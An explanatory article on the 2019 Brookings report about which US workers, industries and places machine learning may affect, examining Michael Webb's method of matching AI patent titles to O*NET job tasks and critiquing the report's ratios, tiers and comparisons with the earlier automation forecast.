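# What Jobs Are Affected by AI? The 2019 Brookings report and Michael Webb's patent method

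## The 2019 report and the automation forecasts before it

*What jobs are affected by AI?*, by Mark Muro, Jacob Whiton and Robert Maxim, is a report on which American workers, industries and places artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to affect most. The three worked at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and published the report on November 20, 2019. They found that better-paid, better-educated workers face the most exposure to AI, along with many factory and farm workers. Ten months earlier, they had reported nearly the opposite about automation in general.

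In the 2019 report, "AI" means machine learning, in which programs find statistical patterns in large amounts of data and use them to make predictions. Chatbots that write essays and code came after the report. Its finding is based on scores from Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who measured how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with descriptions of job tasks.

### Tasks, exposure and scores

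Economists who study technology and work tend to analyze tasks instead of whole jobs, an approach that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane developed in the early 2000s. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may take over while people keep the rest. Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) compared a fast-food cashier with a groundskeeper in their January report, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*. Both workers may have a high school education and similar pay, but their jobs require very different abilities, so schooling and wages are a poor guide to what a machine could do in either job.

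Researchers get lists of tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation in short free-text statements. For example, one of a doctor's tasks is to interpret tests to diagnose a patient's condition. The January and November figures are both based on O*NET, so different descriptions of what people do at work do not explain the gap between them.

Exposure is the degree to which a technology can do, or help with, the tasks of an occupation. Displacement is the replacement of human work in a task by a machine. Exposure does not always lead to displacement, and Muro and colleagues used radiology as an example. Drawing on work by the economist Ajay Agrawal and his co-authors, they noted that image recognition affects just two of the 29 tasks that O*NET lists for radiologists. At the same level of exposure, a hospital with good scan-reading software might employ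 fewer radiologists, or it might have them spend more time advising other doctors.

The November report gives exposure as a standardized score. The average occupation scores zero, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above the average. Sales managers scored 2.77 and restaurant cooks −1.37. The scores rank occupations against each other. They do not measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, so a negative score does not mean that AI can do none of them.

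Ratios between the scores are meaningless because zero marks average exposure rather than no exposure, and a different zero point would give different ratios from the same data. On the summary page for *What jobs are affected by AI?*, Brookings explained that the scores are relative but then mistakenly described people with bachelor's degrees as more than five times as exposed as people with only a high school degree. The figure apparently comes from dividing a score of 0.21 by one of 0.04.

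### The January 2019 forecast

The January report uses occupation ratings from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. *A future that works* (Kane, 2017), a slide presentation of the McKinsey research, explains how the ratings work. McKinsey's analysts split about 800 occupations into some 2,000 work activities, such as greeting customers, and matched the activities to the capabilities they require, from sensing other people's emotions to fine motor skill. The former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2016), who wrote about the research at an earlier stage, counted 18 capabilities: three social, ten cognitive and five physical. The analysts then assessed how far machines could supply these capabilities.

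Each occupation got one percentage, the share of its current tasks that machines could do in the coming decades with technology already demonstrated in some form. Packaging machine operators got 100 percent and management analysts 4 percent. Muro and colleagues weighted these ratings by the number of people in each occupation to get averages for the country, places and groups of workers.

A quarter of US employment, or 36 million jobs in 2016, fell into their high-exposure tier, where machines could do more than 70 percent of the tasks. Another 36 percent (52 million jobs) had medium exposure and 39 percent (57 million) had low exposure, meaning less than 30 percent of tasks. The averages by group, from the January report of Muro and colleagues, show who stood where:

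| Jobs or workers | Average share of current tasks that machines could do |
|---|---|
| All US jobs | 46% |
| Jobs that require less than a bachelor's degree | 55% |
| Jobs that require a bachelor's degree or more | 24% |
| Food preparation and serving | 81% |
| Production | 79% |
| Office and administrative support | 60% |
| Business and financial operations | 14% |
| Workers aged 16 to 24 | 49% |
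| Hispanic workers | 47% |
| Black workers | 44% |
| White workers | 40% |
| Asian American workers | 39% |
| Men | 43% |
| Women | 40% |

Exposure fell steadily as wages rose. This is because collecting and processing information and doing physical work in predictable settings are rated as easy for a machine, while managing people, applying expertise and working in unpredictable settings are rated as hard. Food service and factory work involve many of the easy tasks, and young workers hold many of the food service jobs. Some poorly paid jobs had low exposure, including home health aides at 11 percent and housekeepers at 18 percent. Among the 100 largest metropolitan areas, Toledo, Ohio, was the most exposed at 49 percent, and Washington, D.C., was the least exposed at just under 40 percent.

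The authors called these numbers an upper bound, perhaps an extreme one, because firms often adopt technology long after it becomes possible. McKinsey expected full adoption no earlier than 2065. The authors also described the 70 percent cutoff for "high" exposure as mostly arbitrary, and said their own statistical tests pointed to a cutoff between 75 and 85 percent. A higher cutoff would lower the headline figure of one job in four.

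One further hedge looks important in hindsight. Muro and colleagues wrote that the safety of high earners could change as AI began to press on well-paid, non-routine work, and that at least one new piece of research suggested as much. Their reference list already included an unpublished 2018 manuscript by Webb with the title *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do?*

In November, Muro and colleagues wrote that numerous reports had reached findings similar to the January result. Their examples included Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 Oxford University paper *The Future of Employment*; a 2016 working paper by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries; and a report from the African American Mayors Association. Researchers in this field disagreed about a good deal, but Muro and colleagues thought no shared finding was more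 consistent than that automation would hit the least well-off hardest.

### Why the authors wanted another method

In November, *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* criticized this body of work, including Brookings' own earlier report, for relying on case studies or on experts' opinions about which occupations a machine could take over. It also criticized the work for not distinguishing between robots, software and AI.

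Expert opinion is a reasonable way to assess old technologies such as industrial robots and office software, because specialists have watched them for decades and have a fair idea of what each is good for. It is less reliable when the same experts rate a mixture of old and new technologies. In the Brookings podcast interview *AI will affect better-paid workers, but will it displace them?* (2019), Muro said that AI gets "swamped" in such studies by the larger and better-established fields of robotics and software. He doubted that the studies fully included AI.

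Mixing the technologies probably affects the result more than the other fault does. Suppose experts rate management analysts with robots, rule-based software and machine learning all in mind. Robots can do nothing for the job and rule-based software can do little, so the rating comes out low and barely reflects any ability machine learning has to find patterns in business data. A payroll clerk would get a high rating even if AI didn't exist. Better experts would not fix this as long as they are asked about automation as a whole.

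AI was hard to study on its own in 2019 because there was so little evidence about it. Few firms had adopted machine learning, and half of all AI patents dated from the previous five years. Robotics had an international industry federation and formal standards for classifying robots, and the US national accounts tracked software spending in fine detail, but AI had very little of this kind. Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, who had built their own rubric for judging which tasks suit machine learning, wrote that there was no widely shared agreement on where such systems excel.

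Muro and colleagues observed that people tend to reserve the word "intelligence" for whatever computers cannot yet do, so the definition of AI kept changing. They settled on the narrower term "machine learning," but machine learning was also changing quickly.

Patents gave Webb a way around the shortage of experience, because inventors describe what a technology is for before most firms have bought it. In the podcast Muro called the word matching "very objective," which is a little generous, since Webb still had to judge which patents count as AI. He did not, however, have to judge the prospects of particular occupations.

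### How readers took it, and what the authors answered

The press noticed the conflict at once. *Study Says AI Could Change, Not Steal, White-Collar Work*, a San Jose newspaper story that ran in Governing, noted that the study seemed to contradict earlier ones, "including Brookings' own," but suggested that it might complement them instead. The story also repeated the figure of five times the exposure. Part of the confusion dated from January, when journalists had used "AI" to mean every kind of automation. A Perishable News headline from that month, *‘AI’ To Hit Hardest In US Heartland and Among Less-Skilled* (2019), described the first report in terms that the second would contradict.

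In a follow-up article, *Automation and AI sound similar, but may have vastly different impacts*, Brookings replied that different technologies affect different workers. Robots and ordinary software replace routine work, while machine learning is used for prediction, perception and problem-solving. The article compared the January report, which counted managing people and applying expertise to decisions among the relatively secure activities, with the November report, which listed sales managers and personal financial advisors among the most exposed occupations. The activities that exposed these workers to AI were similar to those that had protected them from robots.

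This explanation is plausible, but the authors had changed their method as well as their subject, and we can't tell from the two reports alone how much of the reversal comes from each. A fairer comparison would apply the patent method to robots and software too. Webb did this and found that low- and middle-skill work was again the most exposed to the older technologies, which supports the authors' explanation.

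The reversal was also less complete than the headlines implied. Indiana and Kentucky ranked first and second among the states in both reports, largely because of manufacturing. Men were also more exposed than women in both. Muro said in the podcast that the tilt toward men reversed the earlier result, but the January figures were 43 percent for men and 40 percent for women.

Muro and his coauthors also answered that exposure does not mean job loss, but some coverage treated it as a threat to jobs. *Watch Out Finance, Business, Tech Workers. Artificial Intelligence Is Coming* (Kearns, 2019) opened with AI "coming for" high-paid professions. In *Don’t worry about robots taking your job — worry about AI* (2019), the radio host Molly Wood took the finding to mean that the more people earn, the more their jobs may be at risk. Muro told Wood that he saw three possibilities. AI could take over the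 routine parts of a job and leave people the judgment, it could take over most or all of the tasks, or it could create new work, such as preparing data to train AI systems. He expected this to happen over about 30 years, the time he thought patented inventions need to come into use. In the Brookings podcast, he said he preferred the word "involvement" to "exposure" because it leaves open whether the effect is good or bad.

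The journalists' darker reading had a basis in what Muro and colleagues wrote. They said Webb's modeling projected negative effects on higher-skill occupations, in line with what robots and software had done to lower-paid ones, and Kearns quoted that passage. The Brookings team chose to define exposure neutrally, but Webb, who built the scores, was more pessimistic. Muro described him as "a bit darker" than the team. Webb told the San Jose newspaper that high exposure need not mean lost jobs, but his paper, as quoted by Governing, warned that older skilled workers might find it hard to adapt because they move less readily between occupations and places and have fewer years left to benefit from retraining.

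Jed Kolko, an economist at the job-search site Indeed, raised a different objection. He worried that the finding would "muddy the water" by drawing attention away from less-educated workers and struggling places. In reply, Brookings' *AI will affect better-paid workers—but that doesn’t mean they’re the most vulnerable* argued that well-paid workers can recover more easily from losing a job because they have degrees, professional contacts and more on-the-job training. It added that many might even gain, citing a finding by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans that advances in AI may be linked to growth in jobs and wages in high-income occupations. It also suggested that concern among the affluent could help everyone, since American politics responds more to economic elites than to average citizens. It still wanted new public spending to go to low- and middle-wage workers.

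According to CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds*, Brookings researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organization, later estimated that roughly 6 million of the workers most at risk of losing their jobs to AI would have great difficulty adapting. The reasons include age and limited savings, and women make up 86 percent of the group. The estimate fits the 2019 report's argument that exposure alone is a poor measure of who needs help, but it fits Webb's scores less well. Many of the most exposed roles in the newer study were clerical and administrative, according to TechRepublic's *AI Threat Is Greater in Jobs With Higher Shares of Women* (2026), whereas office and administrative support scored below average in 2019.

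## Scoring occupations by matching patents to job tasks

Webb's method scores an occupation by how often the activities in its job description appear in the titles of AI patents. For example, if inventors have filed many AI patents on diagnosing diseases, doctors get a higher score. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) applies the same procedure to AI, software and robots. This let Webb compare the scores for software and robots, the older technologies, with what had happened to the workers.

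### From patent titles to verb-noun pairs

No patent classification code corresponds to machine learning, so Webb chose the patents by keyword. He searched titles and abstracts in Google's patent database for "neural network," "deep learning," "supervised learning" and "reinforcement learning." In the May 2019 version of his paper, he also used "unsupervised learning" and "generative model," and found 16,485 patents. When an inventor had filed the same invention several times, Webb counted only the earliest document.

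Webb's keyword list does not include "machine learning", so his data leaves out patents that use only that phrase. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*, later assembled 24,758 US patents on AI for a rival method, and "machine learning" was the most common keyword, appearing in 10,904 of them. *AI exposure, occupational mobility, and post-transition job quality in China*, which also compares patents with job tasks, used 93 keywords. A longer list finds more AI patents, but probably also more that only mention AI in passing.

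Webb used only the patents' titles, because a title usually names an invention's main application, while the abstract and claims are full of technical detail. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, then found each verb and its direct object. For example, "Method for diagnosing diseases" became (diagnose, disease). Webb dropped verbs such as "use" and "have," which don't show what a technology can do.

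Many titles, such as "Methods and apparatus for reinforcement learning," contain no usable pair, and the 16,485 AI titles produced only 8,264 pairs. Software patents produced 711,214, so the AI scores are based on much less data. The pairs still separate the technologies sensibly. Common verbs include "recognize," "predict" and "classify" in AI titles, "record" and "store" in software titles, and "weld" and "move" in robot titles.

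Patents and job descriptions often refer to the same thing at different levels of generality. A patent might mention mammals where O*NET mentions animals, and a thesaurus would not connect the two because they aren't synonyms. Webb therefore replaced each noun with its level 3 category in WordNet, a Princeton database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy with "entity" at the top. At the level that includes "person," for instance, "recognize economist" becomes "recognize person."

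The choice of level is a compromise, because very general categories group unlike things together, while specific ones exclude words too general to appear at that level. Using level 5 would drop more than a quarter of the O*NET pairs. Webb repeated the analysis at levels 2, 4 and 5 and got similar patterns, although the relationship between AI exposure and wages was somewhat weaker at level 5.

### From pairs to an occupation's score

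Each pair then gets a relative frequency, which is its share of all the pairs in a technology's patent titles:

$$rf_c^t = \frac{f_c^t}{\sum_{c \in C^t} f_c^t}$$

In this formula, $t$ is the technology, $c$ is a pair after the nouns have been grouped, $f_c^t$ is the number of times the pair occurs in that technology's titles, and $C^t$ is the set of all pairs in those titles. To save computing time, Webb kept only the most frequent pairs, which make up 80 percent of all occurrences. For AI, that left about 1,000 distinct pairs. A pair that does occur in AI patents can therefore score zero if it is rare.

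The same parser extracts pairs from the O*NET task descriptions, and each one receives the relative frequency of its match in the patents. The occupation's raw score is a weighted average:

$$\text{Exposure}_{i,t} = \frac{\sum_{k \in K_i} \left[ w_{k,i} \cdot \sum_{c \in S_k} rf_c^t \right]}{\sum_{k \in K_i} \left[ w_{k,i} \cdot |S_k| \right]}$$

In this formula, $i$ is the occupation, $K_i$ is its set of tasks, $k$ is one of those tasks, $S_k$ is the set of pairs extracted from task $k$, and $|S_k|$ is the number of those pairs. The weight $w_{k,i}$ averages O*NET's ratings of the task's frequency, importance and relevance in the occupation. The weights for each occupation add up to one.

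Webb illustrated the method with precision agriculture technicians, who use sensors and satellite data to help farmers manage their fields. He listed six of their tasks and gave the frequency of each pair as a percentage. In the table below, the second-to-last column multiplies each task's weight by the sum of its frequencies, and the last column multiplies the weight by the task's number of pairs.

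| Task (shortened) | Weight | Pairs and their frequency in AI patents (%) | Weight × sum | Weight × number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop soil sampling grids or identify sites for testing soil | 0.050 | develop grid 0.050; identify site 0.234; test characteristic 0.084 | 0.0184 | 0.150 |
| Document and maintain records | 0.049 | maintain record 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.049 |
| Analyze geospatial data to determine implications for farming | 0.048 | analyze data 0.469; determine implication 0.837 | 0.0627 | 0.096 |
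| Apply information to reduce environmental impacts | 0.048 | apply information 0.000; reduce impact 0.151 | 0.0072 | 0.096 |
| Install, calibrate or maintain sensors and controls | 0.045 | maintain sensor 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.045 |
| Identify areas that need pesticide by analyzing data to determine insect movement | 0.038 | identify area 0.234; analyze data 0.469; determine movement 0.502 | 0.0458 | 0.114 |
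| Total | | | 0.134 | 0.550 |

Dividing 0.134 by 0.550 gives about 0.24, so on average a pair in these tasks matches 0.24 percent of the pairs in AI patents. The occupation's actual score uses all 22 tasks and is probably lower, since the scores in Webb's chart of all occupations go up to only about 0.2 percent.

The example also shows how much the scores depend on wording. The parser found "maintain sensor" but missed "install" and "calibrate" in the same sentence. A task that yields three pairs counts three times as much as an equally weighted task that yields one, so a wordier description has more influence. The numbers of patents are also small, since a frequency of 0.050 percent amounts to about four of the 8,264 pairs.

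A raw score measures how much patenting is directed at an activity, not how well a machine performs it. A problem that engineers solved with a few patents can therefore score lower than one that thousands of engineers are still working on. Scores are informative only when compared with each other, because nearly every occupation scores above zero. According to the Brookings report, as quoted in ArtsJournal's *New Study*, 740 of 769 occupations had at least one match with AI patents. RAND (2023), which also linked job tasks to patents, found that nearly all occupations were exposed to AI patents to some degree by 2020.

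In the May 2019 version, occupations that involve analysis scored high for AI, and those that depend on dealing with people scored low. Power plant operators, chemical engineers, credit analysts and astronomers were among the occupations with high scores, while chief executives, baristas, university professors and home health aides had low scores. AI exposure peaked near the 90th percentile of wages, whereas robot exposure was highest in low-wage occupations and software exposure was highest in middle-wage occupations.

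### The test on robots and software

Webb's theoretical model leaves open whether exposure helps or hurts the people in an occupation. When a machine takes over a task, the occupation needs fewer hours of human work for the same output. But the output also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it and employers may need more people for the remaining tasks. The net effect depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices and how easily machines can replace people, and patents contain no information about either. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, gives an example of each outcome: self-checkout machines replace cashiers, while autopilot makes pilots more valuable.

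Webb therefore turned to robots and software, which had been in use long enough to leave a record. He scored occupations for exposure to each technology and compared the scores with changes in US employment and wages from 1980 to 2010. Each observation is one occupation in one industry, such as welders in car manufacturing. The basic regression is:

$$\Delta y_{i,j} = \alpha_j + \beta x_i + \gamma Z_i + \varepsilon_{i,j}$$

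$\Delta y_{i,j}$ is the change in employment or wages for occupation $i$ in industry $j$, and $x_i$ is the occupation's exposure, expressed as a percentile of workers. $\beta$ measures how the change in employment or wages varies with exposure. $\alpha_j$ accounts for changes across the whole industry. Without it, the general decline of manufacturing could look like an effect of robots. $Z_i$ contains the control variables, which are workers' education, their initial wages, and how easily firms could move the work abroad, and $\gamma$ contains their coefficients. $\varepsilon_{i,j}$ is the part that the regression does not explain.

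Septiandri and colleagues repeated the test with their own exposure scores. The table compares occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure with those at the 25th, and the ranges come from different sets of controls.

| Technology and outcome | Webb | Septiandri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robots: employment | −9% to −18% | −9% to +18% |
| Robots: wages | −8% to −14% | −2% to −4% |
| Software: employment | −7% to −11% | −3% to −10% |
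| Software: wages | −2% to −6% | −4% to −7% |

The two studies agree fairly well on software, but not on robots and employment. In the second study, employment grew more in robot-exposed occupations before the researchers controlled for education. With that control the estimate turned negative, but it was statistically significant only when they also controlled for initial wages. In their summary, the researchers report the 9 percent fall but not the 18 percent rise. The two studies scored occupations differently, so this does not refute Webb's estimate, but it suggests that the finding on robots and jobs depends heavily on the method.

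Neither study shows that the technology caused the losses. Because nobody assigned robots to occupations at random, the occupations that suit robots may have declined for reasons the controls miss. Causation could also run the other way. If inventors concentrate on work that is already expensive or hard to staff, patents will match the tasks of occupations that employers were already trying to shrink.

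Webb then applied the historical estimates to his AI scores and projected that AI would reduce the 90:10 ratio (the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th) by 4 or 9 percent, depending on which estimate he used. He projected no effect on the top 1 percent. Inequality falls in this projection because the most exposed workers are well paid, and Webb assumes that exposure to AI will hurt them as exposure to earlier technologies hurt factory and office workers.

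That is a strong assumption, since AI could as easily make a professional more productive. Webb's patents don't show which will happen, because a patent on diagnosing disease has the same title whether hospitals use it to replace doctors or to assist them.

### The version Brookings used

The scores in the Brookings report came from an earlier version of Webb's work. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* gives totals of 16,400 patents and 8,000 pairs, which are the May 2019 figures, rounded. Webb posted a new version on November 15, 2019, five days before the Brookings report came out, and last revised it in January 2020.

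The formula and the farming example stayed the same. The later version dropped "unsupervised learning" and "generative model" from its AI keywords, but a simple text search for "supervised learning" would still find "unsupervised learning," so the AI scores probably changed little. The robot search changed more. It originally looked only for "robot," but the later version added words beginning with "manipulat" and excluded medical and chemical patents. The May paper analyzed 961 occupations and Brookings 769, probably because O*NET splits some standard occupations into several narrower ones.

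The larger change was in how Webb interpreted the scores. In May he had not tested them against employment or wages, and he warned readers not to treat them as predictions of job losses. He thought astronomers probably scored high because AI was a useful tool for them. By November he was describing the scores as measures of exposure to automation and projecting its effect on wages. The negative forecast in the Brookings report must reflect this later work, so Brookings combined that forecast with scores from the neutral May version.

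### False matches and missed patents

Matching single words can produce wrong results. Elevator installers scored high for exposure to robots because their tasks include assembling elevator cars. The parser kept "car" and dropped "elevator," so the task matched patents for robots that work on automobiles. The same error could affect any occupation whose descriptions rely on compound nouns. Septiandri and colleagues cite the elevator case as an error in the AI scores, but Webb flagged it in the robot scores.

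Missed matches are harder to spot. Webb compared his scores for lawyers with a 2017 study by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, which used interviews with lawyers and technologists to judge which legal work machines could take over. He treated a score of zero as predicting light impact and any higher score as predicting moderate impact. His scores agreed with the study on seven of eight kinds of work, which made up 95.4 percent of billed hours.

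This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Remus and Levy had rated AI's effect as light for six of the eight kinds of work. A method that gave lawyers zero for everything would have got those six right. The comparison also left out document review, the only kind of work they expected AI to affect strongly, because Webb had assigned O*NET's pair (review, document), which scored zero, to document drafting. His data did include AI patents for document review, but their titles used phrases such as "providing electronic discovery," which the method could not connect to reviewing documents.

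Firms keep some inventions secret instead of patenting them, and Septiandri and colleagues note that patenting rates vary between sectors. An occupation may therefore score low because its industry seldom patents inventions.

The scores also cover only the patents in an October 2017 release of Google's data, which the May 2019 paper used. Patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing, so many inventions from 2016 and 2017 are missing. Large language models came later, and lawyers' pairs for preparing briefs and writing opinions both scored zero.

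### Patents, experts and whole sentences

Despite these faults, there is a reasonable case for using patents rather than expert opinion. Brookings argued that a patent is a prediction backed by money, because applicants pay substantial fees to file. Webb emphasized that an automated method can cover every occupation in the same way and that other researchers can repeat it, although experts who study one occupation closely will be more accurate about that occupation.

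The argument from fees is the weaker of the two. Paying a fee shows that an applicant expects the patent to be worth having, but not necessarily that they expect to build the product. Some firms file patents to defend themselves or to block competitors.

A better argument for using patents is that old ones survive. Webb could score the robots of 1980 from their patents and check the result against census data, but it is too late to collect expert opinions about those robots that aren't influenced by hindsight.

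Septiandri and colleagues later also relied on patents, but matched them to tasks differently. They used a language model to turn each O*NET task, and each patent's title and abstract, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the closest patent for every task. A task counts as affected if its similarity to that patent is above the 90th percentile for all tasks, and an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are affected. Cardiovascular technologists scored highest, with 16 of 25 tasks affected, while elevator installers had only one of 20.

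Comparing whole passages avoids the elevator mistake but introduces others. The method matched counselors' task of developing addiction treatment plans with a patent on planning radiotherapy. It also found a patent for the farming task of maintaining records, which Webb's method had scored at zero, but that patent is for different farm work, predicting soil and plant conditions. Two of the researchers checked 100 matches by hand and reported a score of 0.84 for agreement with each other, which doesn't measure how often the matches were right.

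About 10 percent of all tasks will pass the cutoff regardless of what AI can do, so these scores, like Webb's, only rank occupations against each other.

Under both methods, data analysis is highly exposed and most manual and interpersonal work is not. Septiandri and colleagues also found more exposure in jobs that require a college degree than in those that require high school or less. But the results differ for some occupations. Political scientists scored high in Webb's May 2019 paper but were among the 20 least affected occupations when Septiandri and colleagues used patents from 2010 to 2022. Management analysts, whom Brookings named among the most affected, were also among those 20.

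## From occupation scores to workers, industries and metro areas

Webb's scores describe occupations. To estimate AI exposure for groups such as college graduates and women, or for places such as Detroit, Muro and colleagues had to combine the scores with counts of who works in each occupation, and where. They added no new information about AI at this stage, so the differences they found between groups and places come entirely from differences in the jobs people hold.

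### Standardizing and averaging

The first step restates each raw score as a distance from the average:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sigma}$$

Here $x_i$ is the raw score of occupation $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average raw score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. In his May 2019 paper, Webb weighted occupations by employment when standardizing the scores, so cashiers counted for far more than astronomers. The Brookings scores fit the same approach, because their average across major occupation groups, weighted by each group's share of US jobs, is −0.01. A score of zero therefore represents the exposure of the average job.

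The second step averages the standardized scores for a place or group. For a metro area $m$, the formula is:

$$E_m = \sum_i s_{i,m} \, z_i$$

$E_m$ is the metro area's exposure and $s_{i,m}$ is the share of its jobs in occupation $i$. For an industry or a group of workers, the calculation uses the share of the industry's jobs or the group's members in each occupation.

Muro and colleagues took the shares from two government surveys for 2017. They used the Occupational Employment Statistics (OES), a survey of employers about the jobs their staff do, for industries, states and metro areas. They used the American Community Survey (ACS), which covers households, for education, sex, age and race.

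Everyone in an occupation gets the same score. A sales manager scores 2.77 whether they work in New York or rural Indiana, at a software firm or a furniture store. The averages therefore can't show whether employers in one city are adopting AI sooner, or whether men and women with the same job title do different work.

### Scores by wage, education, sex, age and race

Muro and colleagues called AI a "general purpose technology" like electricity or the computer because nearly every occupation had some match with AI patents. That standard was easy to meet, since Webb's parser extracted 20 to 40 verb-noun pairs from most occupations and only one had to match.

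The pattern by pay is more informative. As in Webb's paper, exposure peaks near the 90th wage percentile, and Muro and colleagues interpreted the decline beyond it as some protection for the very top, such as chief executives. The averages by group are as follows:

| Workers | Average standardized score |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.00 |
| High school | 0.04 |
| Some college | 0.03 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.21 |
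| Graduate or professional degree | 0.15 |
| Men | 0.22 |
| Women | −0.06 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | −0.10 |
| Aged 25 to 54 | 0.13 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 0.10 |
| Aged 65 and over | −0.03 |
| Asian American | 0.19 |
| White | 0.10 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.04 |
| Black | 0.02 |

AI exposure is nearly flat up to "some college," rises sharply at the bachelor's degree and then falls somewhat among people with graduate degrees. The fall may be because many of them teach, and education jobs score −0.37 on average.

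Weighting the table's scores for men and women by their shares of workers in the ACS (52.1 and 47.9 percent) gives an overall average of about 0.09, not zero. High school graduates, at 0.04, are slightly below average even though their score is positive. White workers are almost exactly average, which weakens the report's claim that AI looks "most destined" to affect them and Asian Americans.

The gap between men and women, 0.28, is larger than any gap by education or race. Muro and colleagues attributed it to men's analytic, technical and professional jobs, and mentioned production work in parentheses. A rough calculation using each occupation group's size, score and mix of men and women suggests that construction, repair, transport and production contribute more to the gap than computing and engineering do, about 0.13 compared with 0.05, when measured relative to the average job. Most of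 the rest comes from low-scoring work that women do more often, especially office support.

### "More than five times as exposed"

Muro and colleagues reported on their summary page that bachelor's holders had more than five times the exposure of high school graduates, and people with graduate degrees almost four times. The second ratio matches 0.15 divided by 0.04, and Insurance Journal (2019) was among the outlets that repeated it.

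The same arithmetic would make bachelor's holders seven times as exposed as people with some college. It can't be used for comparisons with people who didn't finish high school, because you can't divide by their score of 0.00. Because of rounding, a published 0.04 could also stand for anything from 0.035 to 0.045, so "five times" could be anywhere from about 4.6 to 6.1.

If zero were set at the average for food preparation and service jobs (−0.92) instead of at the average job, bachelor's holders would score 1.13 and high school graduates 0.96, a ratio of about 1.2.

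Webb's raw scores have a natural zero, where none of an occupation's pairs matches an AI patent, and no occupation can score lower. Restaurant cooks have a standardized score of −1.37, so the natural zero must be at −1.37 or lower on the standardized scale. Measured from −1.37, bachelor's holders score 1.58 and high school graduates 1.41, a ratio of 1.12. A lower zero would shrink that ratio, so bachelor's holders are at most about 12 percent more exposed than high school graduates on Webb's raw scale.

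The remaining gap is 0.17 standard deviations. If both groups' scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about one, a randomly chosen bachelor's holder would have a more exposed job than a randomly chosen high school graduate about 55 percent of the time. The averages do differ, but knowing which group a worker belongs to helps little in predicting how exposed that worker's job is.

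### High, medium and low exposure

Muro and colleagues also sorted jobs into three tiers:

| Tier | Standardized score | Share of US jobs | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Above 0.78 | 18% | 25 million |
| Medium | −0.22 to 0.78 | 34% | 48 million |
| Low | Below −0.22 | 48% | 67 million |

Muro and colleagues ranked occupations by McKinsey's ratings and found the percentiles where the January report's cutoffs of 30 and 70 percent of tasks fell. They then divided Webb's ranking at the same two percentiles, so the cutoffs were not based on anything known about AI. In an endnote, they again called such cutoffs "quite arbitrary."

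This procedure fixes the approximate share of occupations in each tier before anyone looks at the AI scores. Muro and colleagues nevertheless treated the 18 percent as a finding and described the coming disruption as "relatively confined." The tiers can't support that conclusion, because the ranking and the 18 percent would stay the same if AI could do twice as much in every occupation.

The percentiles appear to count occupations rather than workers, so the drop in the high tier's share of jobs, from 25 percent in the January report to 18 percent, probably means only that the occupations at the top of Webb's list employ fewer people than those at the top of McKinsey's.

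The tiers also don't fit well with the report's examples. Muro and colleagues named management analysts among the occupations at the high end of AI involvement, but the analysts' score of 0.73 puts them in the medium tier. Dental hygienists (0.60) and registered nurses (0.44), whose work is largely hands-on, are in the same tier.

### How far the reversal goes

To test the reversal, the table below lists Muro and colleagues' scores for 15 of the 22 major occupation groups alongside national figures for May 2017 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages in Elkhart-Goshen* (2018).

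| Occupation group | AI score | Share of US jobs | Average hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.48 | 0.3% | $13.87 |
| Life, physical and social sciences | 1.19 | 0.8% | $35.76 |
| Computing and mathematics | 1.04 | 3.0% | $43.18 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.86 | 1.8% | $41.44 |
| Production | 0.84 | 6.3% | $18.30 |
| Business and financial operations | 0.64 | 5.2% | $36.70 |
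| Construction and extraction | 0.39 | 4.0% | $24.01 |
| Transportation and material moving | 0.38 | 7.0% | $17.82 |
| Management | 0.25 | 5.1% | $57.65 |
| Legal | 0.14 | 0.8% | $51.62 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.34 | 15.4% | $18.24 |
| Education, training and library | −0.37 | 6.1% | $26.67 |
| Sales | −0.47 | 10.2% | $19.56 |
| Personal care and service | −0.62 | 3.6% | $13.11 |
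| Food preparation and serving | −0.92 | 9.3% | $11.88 |

Two of the five most exposed groups, farming and production, pay well below the national average of $24.34 an hour. Production also employs more people than the sciences, computing and engineering combined. Managers and lawyers, who belong to the two best-paid groups, are less exposed on average than construction and transport workers.

Exposure still rises with pay overall, largely because office support, sales and food service, which together make up 35 percent of US jobs, pay less than average and score below zero. The pattern in January's figures reversed for some groups but not others. Food service went from the most exposed group to the least exposed. Office support fell from well above average to below it, while business and finance moved the other way. Production was near the top both times.

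The industry averages show a similar pattern. The four most exposed sectors were agriculture (1.21), utilities (0.73), manufacturing (0.61) and mining (0.50), followed by professional services (0.47) and information (0.44). Muro and colleagues' heading for these averages put business, finance and technology first, but finance and insurance scored only 0.19, less than construction at 0.28. Accommodation and food services scored lowest, at −0.84.

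Scores for single occupations vary far more than any of these averages. Computer programmers score 1.96 and web developers −0.07, though both write code and earned similar average pay ($85,180 and $74,110). The gap more likely reflects how O*NET words their tasks than a real difference in how machine learning applies to the two jobs. Welders score −0.35, while production workers as a group average 0.84.

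Averaging scores over hundreds of occupations reduces error because accidentally high and low scores partly cancel out. It helps less where one large occupation dominates, as often happens in small cities.

### Reading the metro ranking

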